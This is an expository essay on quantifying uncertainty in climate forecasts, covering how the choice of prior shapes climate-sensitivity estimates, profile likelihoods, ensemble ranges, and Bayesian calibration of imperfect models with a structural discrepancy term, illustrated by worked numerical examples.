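The results differ because the equation stretches one end of the scale and squeezes the other. The sensitivities from 1 to 2 °C correspond to a stretch of λ that is 1.85 units long, while those from 9 to 10 °C correspond to only 0.04 units. In general, a probability density for λ turns into a density for S by the rule

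p(S) = p(λ) × 3.7/S²,

so a flat density for λ becomes one that falls steeply as S rises. Someone who spreads probability evenly over λ is claiming that a sensitivity between 1 and 2 °C is 45 times as probable as one between 9 and 10 °C. Someone who spreads it evenly over S is claiming that the two are equally probable. Both are definite opinions about the climate, and a person who knew nothing would have no grounds for either.

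A uniform distribution on a logarithmic scale treats S and λ alike and gives a 35 per cent chance that S is above 4.5 °C, but it still implies the opinion that S is as likely to lie between 1 and 2 °C as between 5 and 10 °C. The results also depend on the limits. Raising the upper limit for S from 10 to 20 °C increases the chance from 61 to 82 per cent if the distribution is uniform in S, and from 14 to 18 per cent if it is uniform in λ.

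These differences can change a decision. If a city's flood defences are worth building only when the chance of a sensitivity above 4.5 °C is more than 30 per cent, the choice between the two flat priors determines whether the city should build them.

*Confidence, uncertainty and decision-support relevance in climate predictions* (Stainforth, Allen and colleagues, 2007) points out that the parameters of a climate model have the same problem. A cloud scheme can have a parameter for how fast ice falls or for its inverse, how long ice stays in the cloud. Either parameter can describe the same simulations, but sampling evenly from one gives very different results from sampling evenly from the other. Suppose the fall speed lies between 0.5 and 2 in arbitrary units, so that the residence time does too. Sampling the speed evenly puts a third of the model versions below a speed of 1, while sampling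 the time evenly puts two-thirds of them there. The histogram of results therefore depends on which parameter the cloud scheme's developer chose, probably for convenience.

### How far observations can settle the matter

With enough good observations, the choice of prior hardly matters. Suppose that observations give λ as 1.2, with a Gaussian error whose standard deviation is 0.5 or, with better instruments, 0.2. Applying Bayes' theorem to the two flat priors gives these chances that S is above 4.5 °C:

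| Observed λ | Prior even in S | Prior even in λ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No observation | 61% | 14% |
| 1.2 ± 0.5 | 51% | 19% |
| 1.2 ± 0.2 | 7% | 3% |

With the poorer observation, most of the disagreement remains, and the result also depends heavily on the prior's upper limit on S. Under the prior that is uniform in S, moving that limit from 10 to 20 °C raises the 51 per cent to 64. As S increases, λ approaches zero, which is only 2.4 standard deviations from the observed value. The likelihood therefore never falls below about 6 per cent of its peak, so every extra degree the prior allows adds to the upper tail.

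Around 2005 the real evidence was much more like the poorer observation. Frame, Booth and colleagues (2005), in *Constraining climate forecasts*, showed that any probabilistic estimate of sensitivity then depended critically on prior assumptions as well as on the data. With a prior spread evenly over S, the upper end of their 5–95 per cent range was 11.6 °C, which they later corrected to 14.5 °C. Lewis (2014), criticising this work in *Paper justifying AR4’s use of a uniform prior for estimating climate sensitivity*, describes a figure that David Frame and Myles Allen showed at an IPCC workshop in 2004. In that figure, the 95 per cent limit was very high with a prior spread evenly over S, low with one spread evenly over λ, and less than half the first limit with one spread evenly over the observed quantities.

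Frame and colleagues proposed choosing the prior to suit the purpose of the forecast. For a forecast of warming during this century, they reported a 10–90 per cent range for sensitivity of 1.4 to 4.1 °C, with a median of 2.4 °C, and called it "objectively determined". Their later correction also raises the upper limits here. The proposal makes some physical sense. A very high sensitivity takes a long time to have its full effect, so the extreme values matter less for warming by 2100 than for the final warming.

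James Annan, a climate scientist, accepted Frame and colleagues' demonstration but not their remedy. As he understood it, they recommended a prior that is flat in whatever quantity the forecaster wants to estimate. In *comment on frame et al* (2006), he showed that this rule contradicts itself. Suppose an observation gives a positive quantity X as 2 ± 0.5. If the aim is to estimate X, the rule gives a 2.3 per cent chance that X is greater than 3. If the aim is to estimate X⁴, it gives a 7.8 per cent chance that X⁴ is greater than 3⁴. These are the same event, so at least one of the numbers is wrong. They differ because a prior that is flat in X⁴ is proportional to X³ when expressed in terms of X, and so favours large values.

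Annan also disputed that a flat prior expresses ignorance. Under such a prior, a sensitivity between 10 and 20 °C is ten times as probable as one between 2.5 and 3.5 °C, which hardly any climate scientist believes. He suspected that researchers were confusing two questions: what a single study would show if nobody knew anything else about the climate, and how sensitive the climate is, given everything people know. A flat prior is an attempt to answer the first question, and it produces a wider range, but people who use the results generally want an answer to the second.

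Annan and Julia Hargreaves developed the argument in a paper that Curry quotes at length in *Probabilistic(?) estimates of climate sensitivity* (2011). They found that results under a flat prior depend strongly on the prior's upper limit. They also tried priors meant to represent reasonable expert opinion, including a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with much fatter tails than a Gaussian. With these priors, the 95 per cent upper limit for S was close to 4 °C and well below 6 °C. That was rather confident, since the IPCC's very likely range still extended to 5 °C in 2021.

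Judith Curry, also a climate scientist, was unconvinced because she thought scientists knew too little about sensitivity to justify any single probability distribution. Annan and Hargreaves themselves conceded that no prior can represent complete ignorance. Curry suggested other kinds of mathematics, such as Dempster–Shafer theory, which gives a proposition a lower and an upper degree of support instead of one probability. In the example above, someone who considered both flat priors reasonable could report a range of 14 to 61 per cent. Reporting this range is more candid than picking one of the two, but it doesn't help a city whose threshold is 30 per cent, because that threshold falls inside the range.

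Annan's contradiction refutes any rule that automatically makes the prior flat in the quantity of interest, but it doesn't show which prior to use instead. Climate researchers have responded to this problem in three main ways.

### Probability as a judgement that someone will defend

Rougier argued in *Probabilistic Inference for Future Climate Using an Ensemble of Climate Model Evaluations* (2007) that it is a mistake to ask for "the" probability of a future climate. A probability is a numerical summary of what a particular person knows, so a policymaker should ask a climate scientist for the scientist's own probability and the reasons behind it.

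Rougier distinguishes two meanings of "subjective" in reply to the many scientists who object that science should be objective. The word can mean prejudiced, which is bad in a scientist, or relating to somebody's mind, which is true of all uncertainty, including a scientist's probabilities. A scientist can still be objective by assessing the evidence without regard to personal interest. Someone who exaggerates the chance of a catastrophe to draw attention to it is not being objective.

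Rougier requires that such probabilities be consistent with one another under the rules of probability, and that the scientist be willing to defend the prior as a reasonable summary of his or her beliefs. A scientist may say "I know very little about this quantity," but one who says it too often may not seem to be much of an expert.

Rougier argued that the flat priors in the 2004 experiment by Murphy and colleagues were hard to defend. The experiment varied the entrainment coefficient from 0.6 to 9, with a standard value of 3, and he doubted that many of the researchers really considered every value in that range equally likely to be the best one for their model. A flat prior also makes 9.00 as probable as 3 but 9.01 impossible, which makes no sense. A flat prior is not more objective just because it is simpler, and Rougier thought that even a triangular distribution, highest at 3 and falling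 to zero at 0.6 and 9, would be easier to defend.

The choice has a large effect on the 2005 results, because the hottest versions all had the entrainment value of 0.6. Counting versions gives that value about a third of the total weight. If each of the three values instead represents the part of the range closest to it, 0.6 covers everything up to 1.8, which has a probability of 14 per cent under a flat prior and 7 per cent under Rougier's triangle. Reweighting the same runs this way would lower the share of versions above 8 °C from 4.2 per cent to roughly 1.8 per cent with the flat prior, or 0.9 per cent with the triangle.

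A probability of this kind is more useful to a planner than any of the alternatives. The planner can use it directly to compare costs and expected losses, and can question the scientist who gave it. Rougier lists questions to ask, including why one scientist's probability should be a better guide than another's, and whether the scientist really considers extreme parameter values as likely as central ones.

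The approach also resolves the puzzle about labels. The change-of-scale rule converts a scientist's belief about the fall speed of ice into one about its residence time, so the two can't conflict. But the scientist may not have any such belief. Stainforth and colleagues argue that the fall speed in a model has at best a tenuous connection with the speed of any actual piece of ice, so measurements of real ice may reveal little about which values are plausible. Rougier concedes that a prior for a coarse model will often be vague. He recommends that scientists work with statisticians on it, and thinks the effort should be comparable to the thousands of hours that go into building the model. He wrote in 2007 that nobody had yet made such an effort. Even with that effort, two careful experts may arrive at different priors, and the planner will have to decide between them.

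### Statements that depend less on the sampling

Myles Allen, an Oxford physicist who worked on the 2005 experiment, and several colleagues looked for results that stay the same when someone relabels a parameter or runs more versions of one kind. The main idea is to replace counting with a search for the best fit. For each possible sensitivity, the researcher finds the model version that agrees best with the observations z and records how well it does:

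L(S) = the largest p(z | x) among all settings x that have sensitivity S.

Statisticians call this a profile likelihood. If 500 versions have a sensitivity of 3 °C and two have a sensitivity of 8 °C, the histogram is 250 times as high at 3 °C as at 8 °C, but the profile depends only on the best-fitting version at each value. Using residence time instead of fall speed also leaves the profile unchanged, because it does not change any simulation or its fit.

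In the earlier example, where the observed λ was 1.2 ± 0.5, a sensitivity of 10 °C has 25 per cent of the peak likelihood, whichever scale one uses. A 90 per cent confidence interval commonly includes every value with at least 26 per cent of the peak likelihood, which here gives 1.8 to 9.8 °C. The 90 per cent is the approximate share of such intervals that would contain the true value over many repetitions, not the probability that this particular interval does.

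Frame, Allen and their co-authors had themselves confused the two approaches in 2005. They needed a likelihood for the climate's effective heat capacity, which is the heat it absorbs divided by the surface warming over the same period. They drew a large random sample of heat and warming values and calculated the ratio for each. They should have taken the highest likelihood among the sample members with each ratio, but they used a histogram, which shows how many members had that ratio. Nicholas Lewis spotted the mistake, and in a 2014 correction to the original paper, Frame, Booth and colleagues attributed the change from 11.6 to 14.5 °C to this and related errors. They maintained that their main conclusion about priors still held, and noted that later papers had avoided the problem by using profiles explicitly.

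In their 2007 paper, Stainforth, Allen and colleagues applied the same idea to one region, around the Mediterranean. They tested whether the present-day autumn temperature in each of 319 model versions from the volunteer experiment was consistent with nine ten-year averages from the twentieth century. They plotted the best consistency found for each amount of future warming. They had to use autumn because comparing best fits means little when every fit is very poor. In winter, no version had a consistency above 0.0002, and many other variables had the same problem.

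Allen and others also used ensembles to find relationships between quantities they could observe and quantities they wanted to predict. For example, in *Constraining Climate Sensitivity from the Seasonal Cycle in Surface Temperature*, Knutti, Meehl and colleagues used a neural network to relate each model version's climate sensitivity to the size of its seasonal temperature swing. They could then estimate the real sensitivity from the observed swing. If the relationship is tight, the estimate depends little on how many versions lie at each point along it. The relationship must, however, reflect a physical mechanism and still hold in a warmer climate.

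Another method needs only a few runs of a large model. Stott and Forest (2007), in *Ensemble climate predictions using climate models and observational constraints*, describe how Allen and colleagues scaled a model's forecast to correct for its past errors. If a model simulates 1.0 °C of past warming but the observed warming was 0.8 °C, the forecaster multiplies the model's future warming by 0.8, so a forecast of 3 °C becomes 2.4 °C. The uncertainty in the scaling factor carries over to the forecast. This works if the model's fractional error stays constant, which is plausible for global temperature as long as greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate change in much the same way as before.

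For global temperature, Stott and Forest found that this method agreed with one that weights large ensembles of simpler models by their fit to past warming. The agreement is encouraging because the two methods treat the models very differently. But the 2007 paper by Stainforth's team cites a comparison in which scaling and a Bayesian analysis of several different models gave very different results, even at the global scale.

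A planner can use these methods to see which amounts of global warming are hard to reconcile with the record. The profile isn't a probability, so it can't be used directly to calculate expected losses, and converting it into a probability still requires a prior. The researcher also has to choose the observations and the cut-off. More runs can only raise the profile, so a low value may just mean that nobody has tried the right setting. For local forecasts, it is also unclear how to interpret a model version that is consistent with observations of some variables in some regions but not with others, as Stainforth, Smith and colleagues (2009) noted in *The Interpretation and Design of Ensembles of Complex Models for Climate Change*.

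### The range as a lower bound

In 2007, Stainforth and colleagues decided that they should not give probabilities for local climate or for most variables other than global temperature. A forecast for the end of the century concerns conditions that nobody has observed, so researchers can't use observations to calibrate a model for them. The models also have known faults and leave out processes that matter over decades. The team calls it "futile" to weight such models by how well they match today's climate.

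Suppose one version is 5 standard errors away from an observed value and another is 7. A Gaussian likelihood favours the former by a factor of about 160,000, but the sensible conclusion is that both are unrealistic. A researcher can make the weights less extreme by assuming larger errors or comparing only selected variables, but the team considered both practices misleading. They added that models have so many variables that someone could always find a measure that reverses the ranking of any two. Rougier, by contrast, considers a larger error, chosen to represent the model's imperfections, essential to the calculation, provided that the scientist can justify its size.

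Without weights, the ensemble still gives a range. Across 408 model versions in the volunteer experiment, the change in winter rainfall around the Mediterranean ran from −28 to +20 per cent. Stainforth and colleagues ignore the shape of the histogram between those limits and call the range a "lower bound on the maximum range of uncertainty". The phrase means that the uncertainty is at least this wide, because researchers have tried only some of the possible settings and structures. Further runs will probably widen the range. A companion paper from the same year introduced the term "non-discountable envelope", which Stainforth still uses for a set of outcomes that a planner has no good reason to ignore.

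A water company could use the Mediterranean range to test a reservoir. If the reservoir copes with both a 28 per cent loss and a 20 per cent gain in winter rain, the company doesn't need probabilities for the changes in between. But if protecting against the full range costs too much, the company has to decide how much risk to accept, and the range doesn't help with that.

The limits of the range are also less secure than the phrase suggests, because they depend on the design just as the histogram does. The range can still be a lower bound, since the full uncertainty may be wider. The more serious problem is that an extreme result may come from a fault in the model, such as the overly humid stratosphere at low entrainment, which makes 11.5 °C a poor guide to how wide the uncertainty must be. Stainforth and colleagues would exclude a version if its response comes mainly from a process that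 the model cannot represent, or if it is substantially worse than other leading models across a wide range of variables. Both rules require judgement, and one questionable decision about an extreme version can move the limit a long way.

In the lecture slides *My Climate Risk Interdisciplinary Learning Group*, Stainforth (2024) has since extended the argument from parameters to whole models, stating that a probability distribution across different models is arbitrary because "we have no metric for the space of possible models". With a metric, which is a rule for measuring distance, researchers could check whether their models were spread evenly or clustered. There are at least two obvious scales to argue about for S and λ, but none for models with different structures. For example, nobody can say whether a new cloud scheme moves a model further in that space than a finer grid does. Stainforth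 adds that even the parameter space of a single model is undefined, as the ice example shows.

This is a strong objection to counting models, and to any claim that a collection of them is a fair sample. It has less force against Rougier, whose probabilities come from a person's judgement and need no measure of distance between models. A critic can still doubt the value of anyone's judgement about models that don't yet exist.

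The 2024 slides suggest using storylines, which are detailed accounts of credible futures, instead of probabilities. One proposal is to simulate the weather patterns behind the 2003 European heat wave repeatedly in a detailed weather model with warmer seas and more greenhouse gases. A health service could then use the results to check whether its hospitals would cope with a similar summer in a warmer world, without knowing how probable such a summer is.

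Stainforth and colleagues rejected probabilities only for the time being. Their 2007 paper mentions Kennedy and O'Hagan's 2001 method as a possible long-term goal, once climate models have improved. Rougier proposed using much the same method straight away, with the imperfect models already available.

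## Linking an imperfect model to the world with Bayes' theorem

Statisticians working on different problems, such as radioactive contamination and oil production, developed the method that Rougier recommended for climate models. Two papers from 2001 set it out. Both treat a model's output as evidence about the real system and allow for the error that remains when the model has its best possible inputs.

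### Origins in nuclear accidents and oil wells

In *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001) wanted to improve on the usual practice of fitting a model's inputs to observations and then predicting with them. They called this "plug-in" prediction (quoted in uq4covid's *Uncertainty quantification (UQ) glossary*) and objected that it treats the estimated inputs as if they were known.

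Plug-in prediction is overconfident because it uses a single set of input values, when others may fit the observations almost as well but lead to a different forecast. It also ignores the mismatch that even the best-fitting values usually leave, although the same error may well continue into the future. Kennedy and O'Hagan's method keeps all the plausible input values, with a probability for each, and uses the mismatch to correct the forecast. They tried it on data from a radiation release at Tomsk, in Russia, and on a simulated nuclear accident.

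They treated the mismatch as an unknown function and estimated it together with the inputs. O'Hagan (2004), in *Bayesian Analysis of Computer Code Outputs*, suggested that this estimate would be more useful in the long run than the corrected forecasts, because developers could use it to improve the model. He acknowledged that the approach had so far had only a few substantial applications. It has since become common, and *Chapter 8 Calibration and Sensitivity*, a textbook chapter, describes it as canonical.

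Craig, Goldstein and colleagues (2001) applied a similar method to a working oil and gas reservoir in *Bayesian forecasting for complex systems using computer simulators*. Goldstein explains what a reservoir model does in *Bayes Linear Analysis for Complex Physical Systems Modeled by Computer Simulators*. The model's inputs describe the underground rock, including how much fluid the pores can hold, how easily fluid moves through them and where the faults are. From these, the program calculates the pressure and the flow of oil, gas and water at each well. The company operating the reservoir uses the results to plan production and decide where to drill.

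*Notes on statistical modelling for complex systems* (Rougier, 2009) traces the explicit discrepancy term to a 1997 paper on reservoir pressures by Craig, Goldstein and others. Nobody can inspect most of the rock in a reservoir, so the company has to infer the model's inputs from the wells' records. Craig and colleagues combined expert judgement with runs of the reservoir model, and updated the result as they made more runs. Climate modellers also have a slow program, many uncertain inputs and only one real system to observe.

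### From model output to real climate

In his 2007 paper, Rougier wrote the method out for climate. Let y stand for the real climate, which has a past part y_h and a future part y_f. The observations z differ from the real past by a measurement error e:

z = y_h + e.

The real climate also differs from the output of the model g, even at the best input x*, by the discrepancy ε*:

y = g(x*) + ε*.

Suppose the true warming is 0.90 °C, thermometers show 0.85 °C, and the model gives 0.80 °C at its best input. Then e is −0.05 °C and the past part of ε* is 0.10 °C. In practice, nobody can observe either error separately.

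Both equations are true by definition, because each error term is whatever is left over. They become useful once a scientist assigns probabilities to x*, ε* and e. Rougier argues that some such step is unavoidable, because Bayes' theorem can't turn observations of the past into a forecast unless someone has stated how past and future climate are related. Anyone who publishes a probability without stating this relationship has either assumed one implicitly or broken the rules of probability.

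Stating the relationship directly would be very difficult, because the climate has a huge number of quantities linked by physical laws. Rougier compares the problem to predicting the number of heads in ten spins of a coin. A statistician would normally assume that every spin has the same chance of heads, express uncertainty about that chance, and use it to calculate the probabilities of the eleven possible results, which is easier than choosing each probability separately. A climate model provides the same kind of structure. The scientist expresses uncertainty about the model's parameters, and the model's equations turn it into linked probabilities for temperature, rainfall and the other climate quantities.

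For any setting x that a modeller actually uses, the error has two parts:

y − g(x) = [g(x*) − g(x)] + ε*.

Choosing better parameters can remove the part in brackets but not ε*. Both terms make a forecast from a single tuned version uncertain, because the modeller can't be sure of having found x*.

The "best" input is hard to define exactly. Kennedy and O'Hagan noted that "No model is perfect", so the true inputs can't be the ones that give perfect predictions. One setting may also be best for atmospheric pressure and another for ocean salinity. Rougier answers that the physics in the model is approximately the physics of the real climate, so parameters keep some of their real-world meaning. This argument works better for detailed models than for coarse ones, whose parameters stand in for more missing processes.

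To keep the calculation manageable, Rougier assumes that x*, ε* and e are independent, so learning one wouldn't change the scientist's opinion of the others. This is a simplification. Rough weather can cause measurement errors, as in Rougier's example of a seasick technician, so e may depend slightly on the climate. The model's approximations may also break down at extreme parameter values, which would make the discrepancy larger there. Rougier shows that scientists can let the size of the discrepancy vary with the parameters with little extra work. He also gives ε* and e Gaussian distributions with a mean of zero, mainly because this keeps the formulas simple.

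Leaving out ε* implies that the model would reproduce the climate exactly with the right parameters. Rougier remarks that a scientist who believed this would have no reason to improve the model and could spend the rest of their career trying different parameter values. He thinks that setting ε* to zero because it is hard to specify makes researchers' work easier but policymakers' harder.

### How an observation changes the forecast

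The formulas are simplest when there is one observation, such as past warming, and one quantity to forecast, such as future warming. Let σ_e be the standard deviation of the measurement error, σ_h that of the past discrepancy and σ_f that of the future discrepancy. Let ρ be the correlation between the past and future discrepancies. The scientist must supply all four numbers.

An observation affects the forecast in two ways, and one of them is to change the weights of the parameter settings. If x is the best input, the observation differs from the model's output g_h(x) by the past discrepancy plus the measurement error. The variances of independent errors add, so Bayes' theorem gives

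p(x | z) ∝ p(x) × exp{−(z − g_h(x))² / [2(σ_h² + σ_e²)]}.

Compared with the prior, the calibration distribution gives more weight to settings whose outputs are close to the observation and less to the others. This shift is smaller when the discrepancy variance is larger, because a poor match is then weaker evidence against a setting.

Including a discrepancy partly answers the objection that Stainforth and colleagues made to weighting models that all fit badly. If the scientist adds a discrepancy with a standard deviation five times that of the measurement error, the ratio between the weights of versions that miss by 5 and 7 standard errors falls from 160,000 to 1.6. The objection would still hold if the scientist chose the size of the discrepancy only to get reasonable-looking weights.

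Calibration also deals with equifinality, in which different model settings fit the observations equally well. A version with high climate sensitivity can reproduce past warming if it also has strong cooling from aerosols, small airborne particles that reflect sunlight. A version with low sensitivity and weak aerosol cooling may match the record just as well. Tuning would select one version, while calibration gives weight to both, so the difference between their forecasts is kept as part of the uncertainty.

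An observation can also correct the forecast from each setting. If a model has underestimated the sea temperature near the Azores for twenty years, it will probably go on doing so. A scientist who agrees will choose a value of ρ above zero. For a given setting x, the forecast then has the mean

g_f(x) + K(z − g_h(x)), where K = ρσ_hσ_f / (σ_h² + σ_e²),

and the variance

σ_f² − Kρσ_hσ_f.

The correction is K times the amount by which the model missed the past observation. If ρ is zero, so is K, and past errors don't help predict future ones. The complete forecast is the average of these Gaussian distributions over all the settings, weighted by the calibration distribution.

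Craig and colleagues had to describe such correlations for pressures at many wells and times. According to Rougier, they used this covariance between the discrepancy at well i and time t and the discrepancy at well j and time t′:

σ₁² exp{−θ₁(t − t′)²} + σ₂² exp{−θ₂(t − t′)²},

with the second term present only when i and j are the same well. The first term represents an error common to all the wells, while the second represents an error peculiar to one well. Both fade as the times move further apart. If σ₁ and σ₂ are equal, the discrepancies at two different wells at the same moment have a correlation of 0.5. If the model's pressure at one well is too low this month, it will probably be too low there next month too, and other wells may show the same error to a lesser degree.

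Correlations between past discrepancies also matter. If a model makes the same error every year, twenty yearly temperatures near the Azores test it little more than one would. Suppose each year's discrepancy has a standard deviation of 2 °C. The standard deviation of the twenty-year average is 0.45 °C if the yearly discrepancies are independent, but still 2 °C if they are identical. Researchers who fit a model by minimising a simple sum of squared errors in effect assume independence. Rougier warns in his notes that this makes the observations seem more numerous than they are, so the researchers become too sure of the parameters.

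For this reason, several different kinds of observation are usually more informative than many of the same kind. Rougier suggests including indirect evidence about ancient climates, which can help to reweight the parameter settings. He doubts that this evidence can correct forecasts directly, because a model's errors about the distant past are probably uncorrelated with its errors about the coming century.

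### A worked example with three versions

Suppose an ensemble has three model versions, A, B and C, and the scientist considers each equally likely to be the best. Thermometers show past warming of 0.85 °C, with an error standard deviation of 0.05 °C. A planner wants to know the chance that future warming will exceed 4 °C.

If the scientist assumes no discrepancy, the three versions miss the observation by 5, 1 and 3 standard deviations. Their likelihoods are proportional to e^(−12.5), e^(−0.5) and e^(−4.5), which gives B almost all the weight. Only C warms by more than 4 °C, so the chance of that much warming is 2 per cent.

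Now suppose the scientist expects a discrepancy with a standard deviation of 0.2 °C for past warming and 0.5 °C for future warming, with a correlation of 0.6. The variance of the past mismatch becomes 0.2² + 0.05² = 0.0425, so the same misses are only 1.2, 0.2 and 0.7 standard deviations. The correction factor is

K = 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.0425 = 1.41.

Version A was 0.25 °C too cool in the past, so its forecast rises by 0.35 °C. Version C was 0.15 °C too warm, so its forecast falls by 0.21 °C. The variance of each corrected forecast is 0.25 − 1.41 × 0.06 = 0.165, which gives a standard deviation of 0.41 °C.

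| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Past warming in the model (°C) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Future warming in the model (°C) | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Weight without discrepancy | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Weight with discrepancy | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| Corrected future warming (°C) | 2.35 | 3.07 | 4.29 |
| Chance of more than 4 °C, if this version is best | 0% | 1% | 76% |

Multiplying each weight by the chance below it and adding the results gives 27 per cent, over ten times the earlier answer. Most of the increase comes from the weights, because C's weight is no longer close to zero. With a correlation of zero instead of 0.6, the chance would be 30 per cent. The correction brings the three forecasts closer together and narrows each one, which reduces the standard deviation of the overall forecast from 1.07 to 0.85 °C.

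The observation hardly affects the chance of exceeding 4 °C, which would be 29 per cent without it. Even a perfect measurement of 0.85 °C would leave the chance at 27 per cent, because nearly all the uncertainty about the past mismatch comes from the discrepancy.

The answer depends heavily on the scientist's judgement. Halving the standard deviation of the past discrepancy to 0.1 °C lowers the chance from 27 to 20 per cent. The figure of 2 per cent also depends on a judgement, because it assumes that both discrepancies are exactly zero, which few scientists would defend.

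Observations alone can't show how much of a mismatch comes from the parameters and how much from the discrepancy. Version A fits the record if the past discrepancy was about 0.25 °C, and version C fits equally well if it was about −0.15 °C. The paper *Learning about physical parameters* shows with a simple example that leaving out the discrepancy can produce biased and overconfident estimates. Including it makes the two explanations hard to tell apart, and only meaningful prior information can separate them.

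### Forecasting with only means and variances

A full Bayesian analysis needs a complete probability distribution for all the uncertain quantities together. Goldstein argues that this is often unrealistic for very large models. Few people can give a meaningful distribution for so many quantities at once, the computation is difficult, and small changes in the assumptions can change the answer a great deal. Craig and colleagues therefore also set out a simpler version, Bayes linear forecasting. It needs only a mean and a variance for each quantity and a covariance for each pair, which measures how far the two tend to vary together.

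The forecaster starts with the mean and variance of the model's output, averaged over all the plausible parameter settings, and adds the variances of the discrepancy and the measurement error. The observation then adjusts the forecast:

adjusted mean = E(y_f) + [Cov(y_f, z) / Var(z)] × (z − E(z)),

adjusted variance = Var(y_f) − Cov(y_f, z)² / Var(z).

This forecast has the smallest expected squared error of all forecasts that are straight-line functions of z. It agrees exactly with Bayes' theorem when the quantities have a joint Gaussian distribution.

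In the three-version example, the average past warming is 0.80 °C and the average future warming is 3.17 °C. The variance of z is 0.027 from the differences between versions, plus 0.0425 from the discrepancy and the measurement error, or about 0.069. The covariance is 0.167 from the versions plus 0.06 from the discrepancy, or 0.227. The observation is 0.05 °C above its expected value, so the adjusted mean is

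3.17 + (0.227 / 0.069) × 0.05 = 3.33 °C,

with a standard deviation of 0.75 °C. The full Bayesian calculation gives 3.34 °C and 0.85 °C, so the simpler method does well. But a mean and a standard deviation don't determine the chance of exceeding 4 °C. If the forecaster assumes a Gaussian shape, the chance comes out at 19 per cent instead of 27, because the full distribution has an extra hump around version C's forecast.

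Goldstein reports a test of Bayes linear forecasting on a model of a North Sea reservoir with 43 production wells and 13 injection wells. He and Jonathan Cumming used the model and past oil production to forecast production at several wells one year later. They already had the measurements for that year, and every forecast agreed with its measurement to within the measurement error. However, forecasting one year ahead in a reservoir with a good production record is much easier than forecasting the climate in 2100.

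Bayes linear forecasting is fast because it averages over the parameter settings before using the observations, so it never works out which settings are most likely. That is a weakness when the model behaves differently in different parts of its parameter range. In *Bayes Linear Calibrated Prediction for Complex Systems*, Goldstein and Rougier address this by using the observations to estimate the best input, running the model there and including the result in the forecast. They call this extra run the "hat run", after the hat that statisticians write over an estimated quantity. The observations determine where the run takes place and also adjust the forecast directly, so the formulas have to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

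Goldstein and Rougier demonstrated the method on the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north near the surface and returns cold water at depth. Extra fresh water can make it collapse, which could cool the north-eastern Atlantic by several degrees. They wanted to forecast how large the flow of fresh water, measured in sverdrups (Sv, millions of cubic metres per second), must be to shut the circulation down. They used a small model by Kirsten Zickfeld and colleagues that has five uncertain parameters and divides the Atlantic into four compartments, each with its own temperature and salinity.

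They ran the model 30 times and compared the results with six numbers describing the present Atlantic: three temperatures, two differences in salinity and the strength of the overturning. The numbers came from CLIMBER-2, a more sophisticated climate model that other researchers had tuned to the Atlantic, so the forecast was for CLIMBER-2's circulation, which they used as a substitute for the real ocean's.

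| Information used | Standard deviation of the collapse point (Sv) |
| --- | --- |
| 30 runs, no observations | 0.077 |
| 30 runs and the six observations | 0.023 |
| The same, with about 100 ordinary runs | 0.020 |
| The same, with about 1,000 ordinary runs | 0.018 |
| 30 runs, the six observations and one hat run | 0.016 |

The single hat run reduces the uncertainty more than 100 or even 1,000 ordinary runs would, although the figures for those are optimistic estimates. It shows how the model behaves where the best input probably lies, while ordinary runs are spread across the whole parameter range. The special formulas for the hat run matter as much as its location. If Goldstein and Rougier had treated it as an ordinary member of the ensemble, it would have reduced the uncertainty by only about half a per cent, instead of 30 per cent.

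The hat run also moved the forecast, from 0.148 ± 0.023 Sv to 0.132 ± 0.016 Sv. This narrow range depends on a small discrepancy. Goldstein and Rougier first chose a discrepancy variance 100 times as large, but reduced it when the model matched the six observations much more closely than that variance implied. None of those observations concerned the collapse point. When they kept the original variance for the collapse point and reduced only the others, the forecast became 0.132 ± 0.052 Sv, more than three times as uncertain.

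### More runs or a finer model?

In a full Bayesian forecast, the ensemble has a definite purpose. The probability of an event is an average over every possible parameter setting, and nobody can run the model at all of them. The ensemble provides an approximation:

P(event | z) ≈ Σ wᵢ f(xᵢ).

Here the settings xᵢ are random draws from the prior, f(xᵢ) is the chance of the event if xᵢ is the best input, and the weights wᵢ are proportional to the likelihoods and add up to one. The three-version example used this sum with three terms. Rougier summarizes the procedure as "sample from the prior, weight by the likelihood".

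Mathematicians call this kind of approximation numerical integration. It avoids the problem with counting ensemble members, because extra runs make the estimate more accurate but don't change the quantity it estimates. If the designers run more versions of one kind than the prior implies, they can compensate by giving each of those versions less weight.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on the number of runs, which depends on how long each run takes. Halving the width of a climate model's grid boxes quadruples their number and usually requires time steps half as long, so each run takes about eight times as much computing. A centre that has enough computing time for 800 runs of the coarse model can do 100 runs of the finer one, or 12 if it halves the width again. If the true answer is 27 per cent and all the runs have equal weight, the standard error of the estimate is at most about 1.6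 percentage points with 800 runs, 4.4 points with 100 and 13 points with 12.

A finer model's parameters are closer to measurable physical quantities, so experts can judge them more easily. Its discrepancy should also be smaller, so the forecast depends less on the scientist's opinion of the model's errors. Extra runs of a coarse model make the calculation more precise, but they don't reduce the discrepancy or make the parameters easier to judge. Still, Rougier feared that climate scientists would naturally go too far towards detail. He thought a model they could run only once or a handful of times was of little use for estimating probabilities.

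Unequal weights make a small ensemble even less adequate. A common measure of how many runs effectively contribute is 1/Σwᵢ². In the three-version example it is 2.8 with the discrepancy but only 1.04 without it, because B then has nearly all the weight. A finer model with a smaller discrepancy will tend to concentrate the weight in the same way, so it may need more runs than the coarse model, even though the centre can run it fewer times.

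Scientists can learn more from each run by choosing the settings carefully. A Latin hypercube design, for example, spreads the runs evenly over the range of each parameter, and a sequential design uses the results so far to choose the next setting. Rougier thinks it "almost reckless" to pick settings purely at random when a single run may take hundreds of hours. He also proposed that anyone publishing a probability from a climate model include a 95 per cent confidence interval for the error due to the limited number of runs. He expected these intervals to show fairly quickly whether modelling centres were using too much of their computing time on detail.

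## Judging how large the structural error is

The three-version example used assumed standard deviations for the past and future discrepancies, but a real forecaster has to estimate them. This is hard because the discrepancy covers whatever the model leaves out, including processes nobody has thought of.

Scientists can check the discrepancy they have stated for the past by working out which observations the model and that discrepancy should produce, then seeing whether the actual record would be surprising. Rougier acknowledges that there is no such direct check for the future discrepancy or for its correlation with the past one. He advises scientists to keep the values they choose for the future consistent with those for the past and, where possible, to include past quantities that resemble those in the forecast.

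### Asking the experts

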